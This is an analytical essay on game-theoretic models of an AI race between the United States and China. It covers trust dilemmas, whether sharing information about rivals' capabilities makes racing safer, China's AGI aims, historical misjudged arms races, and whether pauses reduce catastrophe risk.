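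In a trust dilemma like this one, a misunderstanding can cause a race that nobody wants. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both countries would prefer to hold back together, but if each sees only a 60 percent chance that the other will do so, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. Both therefore race and get 2 instead of 4.

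A government's rival makes the same calculation, so the rival's choice depends on what it believes about that government. The government may be certain that its rival would prefer mutual restraint and still be unable to predict what the rival will do, because it may not know whether the rival expects restraint in return.

If a country holds back while its rival races, its payoff is 2 lower than if it had raced too. If it races against a rival that would have held back, its payoff is only 1 lower than if it had held back too. Because the first mistake is worse, even an unbiased government should race unless it is fairly confident that the other side will hold back.

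If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, it is better than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the probability. A government would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, so learning about the rival's aims wouldn't change its decision.

That is true only if the countries choose once. If they choose repeatedly, each can threaten to race later if the other races now, but the threat works only if each can tell what the other is doing. The two countries may also have different payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 to one country and 3 to the other, the first will always race, so the second should race too. A country that would like to hold back therefore has to find out its rival's payoffs.

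### Which game describes AI?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

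Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous. A rival that saw its nuclear deterrent about to become useless might attack the data centres before the work was finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. The few people in charge of such a system could use it to end democracy at home. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

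They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper matches their argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also holds back is above just 1/9.

Another of their examples shows how an estimate of the rival's aims can decide whether a country builds superintelligence. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. If better information lowered the 20 percent estimate to below 10, the same reasoning would favor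 stopping.

The argument works only for leaders who agree that racing alone would be so dangerous. A president who trusted the engineers to keep control, and doubted that China would dare to attack, could still prefer to win. Matt Sheehan tells Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage. He says nuclear security specialists also find the idea of such an advantage hard to accept. If they are right, the case for racing to superintelligence is weaker, but so is Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint, because both assume that superintelligence would be decisive.

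A model from RAND, an American research organisation, covers both games. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to a normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore brings an extra benefit, before the cost, of

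*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *g* is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Their payoffs imply that a country should keep to the normal pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above *g*/*c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so *g* is 24. If the harm to each country from the danger is 40, a country should hold back when it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will too. If the harm is 24 or less, it should never hold back.

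All four kinds of knowledge matter in this calculation. Capabilities affect *x*, the slower country's chance of winning. Aims affect how much more a country values coming first than second, and safety practice affects *c*. The rival's beliefs about one's own side affect whether it will hold back. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge it the same way, so their model can't show how often misunderstanding causes a race. They suggest studying differing perceptions in later work.

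*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. The paper assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. Whether a state would stop depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

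For two equally capable states, when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these thresholds:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

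In the trust dilemma, the worse the feared catastrophe is, the less sure a state must be of its rival before pausing. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 48 percent likely to pause. If it is six times as bad, the threshold falls to 13 percent.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. But their evidence comes mostly from open letters, American opinion polls and the actions of Western governments. It reveals little about Chinese leaders, whose fears matter just as much in the model. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories said an AI apocalypse was a remote worry while they were still behind the Americans.

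Chinese views may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

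### Why governments underinvest in understanding

A government has to interpret what it sees of a rival, and many preparations for defence look the same as preparations for attack. This causes the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis analysed the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

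Anthropic's Mythos is a recent example, because the same skill helps companies repair their software and attackers break into it. Mint reports that Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the model. In August, Zhipu said it had matched it. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, later wrote that Mythos and a similar OpenAI model could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American assurance that the model was for defence would not have settled the matter, since a country planning an attack would say the same.

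Better understanding could ease such fears, but several things discourage governments from seeking it. One is that contact with the rival draws suspicion, and some American scientists gave up legal collaborations during the China Initiative for fear of it. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, writes that cooperation with China is "anathema" to many people in the American AI industry and government. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass remarks that Trump doesn't seem worried about looking "weak on China", which suggests that other politicians are. Kulacki and Hass both favour less confrontation and may overstate this fear, but the scientists' decisions are independent evidence of it.

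A laboratory can also hide a result simply by not publishing it, while an outsider may need months to discover it. Governments often have good reason to be secretive. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control agreements are rare. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal information that an enemy could use against it.

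Officials have their own reasons to lean towards alarm. An analyst who reports that a rival isn't building a weapon will take the blame if one appears. A false alarm may cost the country a great deal of money, but some of that money often goes to the analyst's own agency. These incentives add to the caution that even an unbiased government would show.

The rival also benefits when a government understands it better. In the trust dilemma above, replacing a race with mutual restraint gains each country 2. A government that counts only its own gain would spend up to 2 on the knowledge that makes this possible, even though that knowledge is worth 4 to the two countries together. But a gain of 2 could still justify a large budget, so this doesn't fully explain why governments neglect such knowledge. A harder problem is that neither government can secure mutual restraint alone. Even if American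 analysts understood Chinese aims perfectly, Beijing would still race if it misjudged Washington.

### Signs of neglect

Nobody measures mutual understanding directly, but the number of students abroad is a rough substitute. The Institute of International Education's Open Doors surveys counted about 11,600 American students in China in the 2018–19 academic year and fewer than 500 in 2022–23, when about 290,000 Chinese students were in the United States. But the American figure includes only students who earned credit at an American college, and China's long border closure during the pandemic caused much of the fall.

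Enrolments in Chinese courses at American colleges fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2021, according to surveys by the Modern Language Association. Chinese research has also become harder to access from abroad. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers.

These figures show that Americans have less contact with China, but they are weak evidence about AI. Most exchange students don't study AI policy, and translation software lets people read Chinese documents without learning Chinese. Neither government publishes how many analysts it assigns to the other's laboratories. Chinese researchers probably know American AI better than Americans know Chinese AI, since so many of them read English and have studied in the United States, but officials in Beijing still may not understand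 what an American president would do.

### Three misjudged rivals

Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to build its own. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might use it to make a weapon. The warning was reasonable at the time. But in 1942, the year the United States set up the Manhattan Project, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German work continued as a much smaller reactor project.

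American investigators found convincing evidence that Germany had largely given up on building an atomic bomb only in November 1944, in papers that a German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg. By then the Americans had been racing a rival that had largely dropped out for about two years. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Overestimating the German programme had sped up work on the American bomb, and the work did not slow down when the mistake was discovered so late.

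Americans misjudged Soviet capabilities during the missile gap scare of the late 1950s. After Sputnik, intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy promised in the 1960 presidential campaign to close the gap. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

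Spying solved this problem because the Americans needed to count things a camera could see. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. As with the atomic bomb, the government got better information after it had committed to a programme that had other supporters.

A more recent case concerned the other side's aims. In the Brookings collection, Edelman recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing each suspected the other side of putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, or close to it, even though experts widely understood that the AI of the time was unreliable. Edelman thinks the officials combined the technology's worst features with the worst they could imagine of their adversary, and found the result so frightening that they felt they had to plan for it.

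In November 2024, after long unofficial talks, the two presidents pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The pledge makes the suspicion look exaggerated but doesn't disprove it, because neither country let the other inspect its systems. The sentence that Edelman quotes covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still help to detect an attack or advise the people who decide. Patricia Kim, in the same collection, describes the pledge more broadly, as excluding AI from nuclear command and control.

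### Is China pursuing AGI?

The most important dispute about Chinese aims is whether China is trying to build AGI. Chan (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI and care more about getting AI widely used. He added that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI.

Others describe the government's priorities similarly. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that official discussion in Beijing focused on economic and industrial uses. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) emphasises wide domestic use that officials can monitor and steer. Kulacki reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university said AGI was not driving Party policy, though this is one unnamed person's account.

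Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, strongly disagrees. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) calls AGI a top-priority project and argues that the Party sees frontier research and wide use of AI as two parts of one strategy. Wide use brings growth and political support, while frontier research promises independence from foreign technology.

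Johnson's best evidence is government funding. In 2020 the city of Beijing and national ministries backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In 2023 the city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI", with shared computing power and money for research on large models. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in 2025 Shanghai began a programme on several branches of it.

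The evidence about national leaders is weaker. Johnson says that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions but concedes that Xi didn't use the term. Johnson also treats the AI+ plan of August 2025 as making "applied AGI" a national goal, because it promotes AI agents and large models throughout the economy. But a government could want both without wanting a machine that matches people at every mental task.

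Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much more modest idea. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks readers could safely assume the modest meaning in the government's 2017 plan but no longer can. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and mentions general-purpose large models separately, which suggests that the term there means AGI. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's summary leaves AGI out and officials have many nearer-term problems for AI to solve.

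ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* asks separately about policymakers, laboratories and investors, which is useful because the case that Chinese laboratories want AGI is much stronger than the case that the Chinese government is racing for it. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu planned to use money from a stock market listing for the same purpose. In July 2026 Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would focus for two years on AI that can improve itself. The blogger jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

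American observers may also be looking for the wrong kind of project. Many in the United States expect AGI to come from software that writes better software. Many Chinese scientists think it will need to learn from the physical world through robots, which suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes leading state-funded institutes exploring this route. Observers who count only large language models as work on AGI would miss it. But the Chinese government also wants robots because the country's workforce is shrinking, so counting every robot programme as work on AGI would exaggerate the effort.

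Qian also points out that Chinese laboratories can do much of what Americans call self-improvement without using the name, which makes official language weaker evidence on either side. Automating research is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

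Chan is probably right about the Chinese central government's priorities, and Johnson is right that Chinese governments have funded work on AGI for years. In the United States, too, companies pursue AGI more directly than the government does. A Chinese analyst could easily overestimate the US government's commitment to AGI, because in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it. Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy.

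A government in a trust dilemma most needs to know what its rival would do if it held back, and even a complete answer about whether the rival is pursuing AGI would not tell it that. A country that is pursuing AGI might stop if its rival did, and one that shows little interest today might start as soon as it saw a chance to take the lead. Five-year plans and company speeches describe what China intends to do as things stand, but not what Beijing would do if the United States held back.

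## Whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

The argument's fourth premise is that rivals who understood each other better would race more safely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal study of the question, found nearly the opposite for knowledge of capabilities. In its model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, disaster was more likely when the teams knew their own capabilities, and often more likely still when they also knew each other's.

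### Why information can be dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team that goes from full safety to none therefore raises its score by 1 but is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

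A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Its score when a rival wins safely depends on *enmity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

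A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it has little reason to take the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams cut safety to compensate, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong team cuts safety as well if its rival is close behind. This difference matters more when capabilities vary widely. When μ, which measures that variation, is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if each knows both.

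Openness can be safer when teams are less averse to losing. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if the teams can see each other's capabilities and 56 percent if they can't.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in this model, but nobody can choose to return to it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that condition, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

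### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. They give each of two states a research capability *x*, again between 0 and μ, and let it choose a safety level *s*. The state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, and the chance that state 1 wins is

*P* = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

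The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73 percent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the 2013 model, in which the leader always wins.

With enmity written as η, state 1 can expect

*s*₁*P* + (1 − η)*s*₂(1 − *P*).

The first part is state 1's chance of winning safely. The second is the chance that its rival wins safely, multiplied by how much state 1 values that outcome.

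Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions, in which neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own (private information), or both know both (public information). Ignorance is always at least as safe as private information. Whether public information is safer than private depends on *m*. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above that.

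The switch happens because disclosure has two opposing effects. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take precautions with little risk of losing, and the laggard has little hope of winning by cutting them. But states that learn they are close both cut safety. They have less reason to do so when luck plays a large part in the race, because cutting safety then gains a state little even against an equal. States that know each other's positions respond quickly by becoming more careful, while the others adjust more slowly and the weak ones among them go on taking risks.

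Even where openness is riskier, the difference can be small. In the same example, if the slightest lead decides the race, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49 percent with either private or public information.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Gan's racing figures imply a value of very roughly 5 or 6, if safety accounts for the four extra years that laboratories take under a common limit. That is too close to the switching point to tell which condition would be safer.

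Decisiveness probably rises as engineers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have gained a country nothing. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish sooner. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities will be safer early on than near the end. Frontier AI may already be well along that course, since laboratories can predict much of what they will gain from more computing power.

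### Equal and unequal rivals

An example shows how much depends on what rivals discover. Suppose each state considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster (η = 1) and the race is highly decisive (*m* = 10). A state then cares only about *s* × *P*, its chance of winning safely. More safety makes a victory more valuable but less likely. The best balance is

*s* = 1 / [*m*(1 − *P*)],

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A state that is likely to win can afford more safety, because a little less speed hardly threatens its lead.

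Equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning, so each chooses a safety level of 1 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.2. The winner then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows what happens when one state is ahead in capability and both know it.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
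| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 80% | 58% |
| 1.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 90% | 9% |

With a gap of 1.11, the leader could take every precaution and still be slightly ahead of a rival that took none. The laggard remains reckless, but it wins only about one time in ten. The chance of disaster is therefore 0.099 × 0.889, or 8.8 percent.

Two states that learn they are level fall in the first row, and two that learn they are far apart fall in the last. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often states would make each discovery. The leading American laboratories are closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so by this reasoning comparing capabilities with one another is riskier for them than comparing with those competitors.

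Equal rivals are also much less dangerous when the race is less decisive. When *m* is 5, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. When *m* is 2, both take full precautions.

In the example, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laboratory that is losing a race may also run dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also count the loser's precautions. If both states' precautions count equally, the equal rivals in the first row cut their safety from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. Each state's caution still slows it down as much as before, but the state now controls only half of the safety it gets in return.

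### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate what states do when they can see each other's capabilities and when they can't. Sputnik is their example of states discovering that they are close. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but after the Soviet launch the United States hurried and put up its own satellite within four months. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

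South Africa's secrecy seems to have prevented a race. Its government had built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and its rivals did not rush to match them because they didn't know how far the programme had got. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the missile gap scare, when Americans wrongly thought they were far behind the Soviet Union and built missiles as fast as they could.

Four cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it, and the missile gap fits the model poorly. States in the model may be uncertain about a rival, but they are never wrong about the range of capabilities it might have. American fears of Soviet missiles and of a German bomb were mistaken. Better information can correct an exaggerated fear before a government acts on it, and none of the model's three conditions accounts for that benefit.

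### A laggard that can still win

In the example above, a wide gap makes the race safe because the laggard hardly ever wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies races in which the laggard has a better chance of winning.

In the model, two states know how far each has got and learn more over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough learns enough for the technology to be safe, but its rival may win first.

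When enmity is high, a laggard with fairly effective technology dreads losing and will deploy that technology before it knows how to do so safely. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance at less risk. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one in this case. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard takes risks only after it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous.

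China resembles the capable laggard, because its best models are only months behind. Telling Chinese leaders exactly how far behind they are might not calm them. If they thought an American victory would be catastrophic, they might respond by taking more risks while they still had a chance.

Stafford and colleagues also warn that openness can change the gap as well as reveal it. A state that learns how far ahead its rival is may also learn some of the rival's methods, which could turn a laggard with no chance into one willing to gamble. If offensive hacking made secrets impossible to keep, they expect that a state with a temporary lead would take greater risks to use it before it disappeared.

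### When a rival can respond

In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to what its rival does. When rivals choose repeatedly, openness can also help each side respond to the other's choices.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid that risk by *pacing*, which means advancing no faster than safety research. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

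Greater capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose that at top speed α is 20 percent a year and β is 10 percent, and that safety research moves at half the top speed (*g* = 0.5). If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5 percentage points a year. If a firm takes its rival's speed as given, racing adds (1 − *g*)α, or 10 points, to its own profit growth.

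The result depends on how these gains compare with the yearly risk of disaster from racing:

- Below 5 percent, the firms race. Even if both could commit to pacing, they would earn more by racing together.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Each prefers to pace if the other responds in kind, much as in a trust dilemma.
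- Above 10 percent, only pacing is an equilibrium, because racing is no longer worth the risk even against a rival that always races.

If the risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

A firm can't respond to a rival's progress if it can't see it, and laboratories often have better models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lasting lead during this delay, before its rival sees what has happened and starts racing too.

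In the middle range, firms can keep pacing only if they see each other's progress soon enough. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a constant risk, the longest delay under Fudenberg and Koh's formula is about five months if the annual risk is 5.5 percent, about two years at 7 percent and about six years at 9 percent. Firms that fear disaster only slightly more than they value racing therefore need to see each other's internal progress quickly to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their unreleased models.

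This is consistent with the earlier warning about information. In a one-off race, a state that discovers its rival is level has a reason to cut safety immediately, but in a continuing race it also has to consider that the rival will see it speed up and respond. Visibility makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still an equilibrium in the middle range. Two firms with perfect information about each other's models could keep racing because each expects the other to.

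### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

Knowing a rival's capabilities doesn't reveal whether it is willing to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each race at a fixed speed until they stop for good. Each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each suspects the other may be the kind that never stops.

In one of their examples, disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing, and each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. Even that little trust can be enough, because racing is so likely to end in disaster. But faster detection does not always help:

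- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, two willing firms may both stop at the start, or both may race forever.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race.
- If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and there is a limit on how likely two willing firms are to race forever. The limit is about 30 percent if detection is instant.

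Faster detection does harm at first because a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does. A firm that expects to find out soon whether its rival has stopped would rather keep racing until it knows. If both firms do this, neither stops. When detection is faster still, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow before the delay does much harm.

Below a certain level of trust, transparency makes no difference. If each firm in this example thinks there is less than about a 5 percent chance that the other would ever stop, both race no matter how quickly each learns what the other is doing. Public statements about pausing raise trust only if rivals believe them. Fudenberg and Koh note that at Davos in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would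 be very hard to enforce.

### Aims and safety practice

Most of the results about information concern capabilities. Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford all assume that each side knows how much the other minds losing, but governments often have to guess, and their guesses affect how much they themselves fear losing.

A government has less to fear from a rival's victory if it expects the rival to use AI mainly in factories than if it expects conquest. In the race between equals, where *m* is 10, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(*m*η). If both came to see the other's victory as half as bad as a disaster instead of equally bad, each would double its safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 percent. If they saw it as only a fifth as bad (η = 0.2), both would take full precautions.

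Knowing a rival's aims is more clearly valuable than knowing its capabilities, because lower enmity never increases the danger in any of the three models. But learning about a rival's aims doesn't always lower enmity, since a government may discover that the rival is more hostile than it thought. The case for studying aims is therefore strongest when fear exceeds the evidence, as it apparently did around 2020, when officials in Washington and Beijing suspected each other of handing control of nuclear weapons to AI.

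Learning about a rival's safety practice can also help or harm. In the same example, with η back at 1, a state that expects an equally capable rival to take no precautions does best with a safety level of 0.13. Its best level rises to 0.39 if it learns that the rival's level is 0.5, and to 0.80 if it learns that the rival takes every precaution. A careful rival is slower, so a state can be more careful and still compete. The paid players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to play less safely after they saw an opponent take a risk.

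If governments assume the worst when they know nothing about a rival's precautions, even news that those precautions are mediocre could make both sides safer. But the benefit would not last if the rivals could keep revising their choices. A state does best by being slightly less careful than a careful rival, which gives the rival a reason to cut its own precautions. If neither can penalize the other for cutting safety, both eventually return to a safety level of 0.2. A single reassuring report about a laboratory's testing is therefore much less useful than a way to check that the testing continues.

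Giving a rival better safety methods, which is different from telling it what precautions one takes, can backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states may avoid it, and the overall chance that the race ends in disaster is then only about 4 percent. If better methods cut the risk per deployment to 16 percent, both states deploy the powerful version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent.

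A larger improvement would still make the race safer. A small one might too if the rivals are bitter enemies, since they may already be using their most dangerous technology. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or focus on making less powerful systems safe enough that states choose them instead.

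## Whether a slower race is a safer one

The argument's fifth premise is that neither side would use the extra time to work on safety. A delay gives researchers longer to learn how to control AI before the most powerful systems arrive, but it also gives existing systems longer to do harm. Whether the total danger falls depends on how much people learn in the meantime.

Gan separates these effects in the takeoff model that gives 18 months for a race and 69 months under a common limit. In that model, the danger of a catastrophe per month is

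(*h* + *k* × *f*) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the monthly danger from using a system as capable as the current one. Capability rises at speed *f*, and each unit gained carries a danger of *k*, because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. *S* is safety knowledge, such as methods for testing or aligning models. It reduces both dangers in the same proportion, and raising *S* by 0.69 halves them.

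If nobody learns anything about safety, slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe. In a 12-month programme, for example, existing systems and new advances might each add 1 percentage point of hazard a month, or 24 points in all. At half the speed, the programme takes 24 months and makes the same advances, which still add 12 points, but existing systems now add 24. The total rises to 36 points, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 21 to 30 percent. Gan finds that in the full model, too, delay without safety learning adds danger at every speed.

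Delay can greatly reduce the danger if safety research done in the meantime makes later stages safer. Gan's baseline assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which Gan treats as the effect of a one-year pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

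### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a short pause is worthwhile. The hazard saved by each month of pause is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly danger of standing still. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117.

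The value of a one-month halt then falls as the race goes on. After about month 16 of 18, a halt does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to reduce. A one-month halt just before the end, with no safety research, would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 86 percent.

The table applies Gan's formula to a year-long pause at the start. After the pause, development continues as it would have without one.

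| Safety learning during the pause | Chance of catastrophe if it is 75% without a pause | If it is 25% without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% |
| Half the usual rate, with all computing power serving customers | 57% | 16% |
| The usual rate | 40% | 10% |
| About twice the usual rate, with computing power moved from capability to safety research | 15% | 3% |

All four pauses last a year, and the first achieves nothing. The 25 percent figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. Gan's 75 percent is high compared with surveys of AI researchers, which report medians of 5 to 10 percent for the danger from AI. Gan also counts danger only until AI surpasses the best human experts, assuming that such an AI could then help control its successors.

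### A race slowed by rivalry

If the loss of research exchange between rival powers cut AI research output by 30 percent, the race in Gan's model would lengthen to about 22 months. If safety research continued at its usual rate, the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 66 percent.

But safety researchers also learn from colleagues abroad. If they too learn 30 percent less each month, Gan's equations give an 83 percent chance of catastrophe, so the slower race is more dangerous than the fast one. The two effects cancel out if safety research slows by about 16 percent. Gan's model has three American laboratories and no Chinese ones, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict the outcome.

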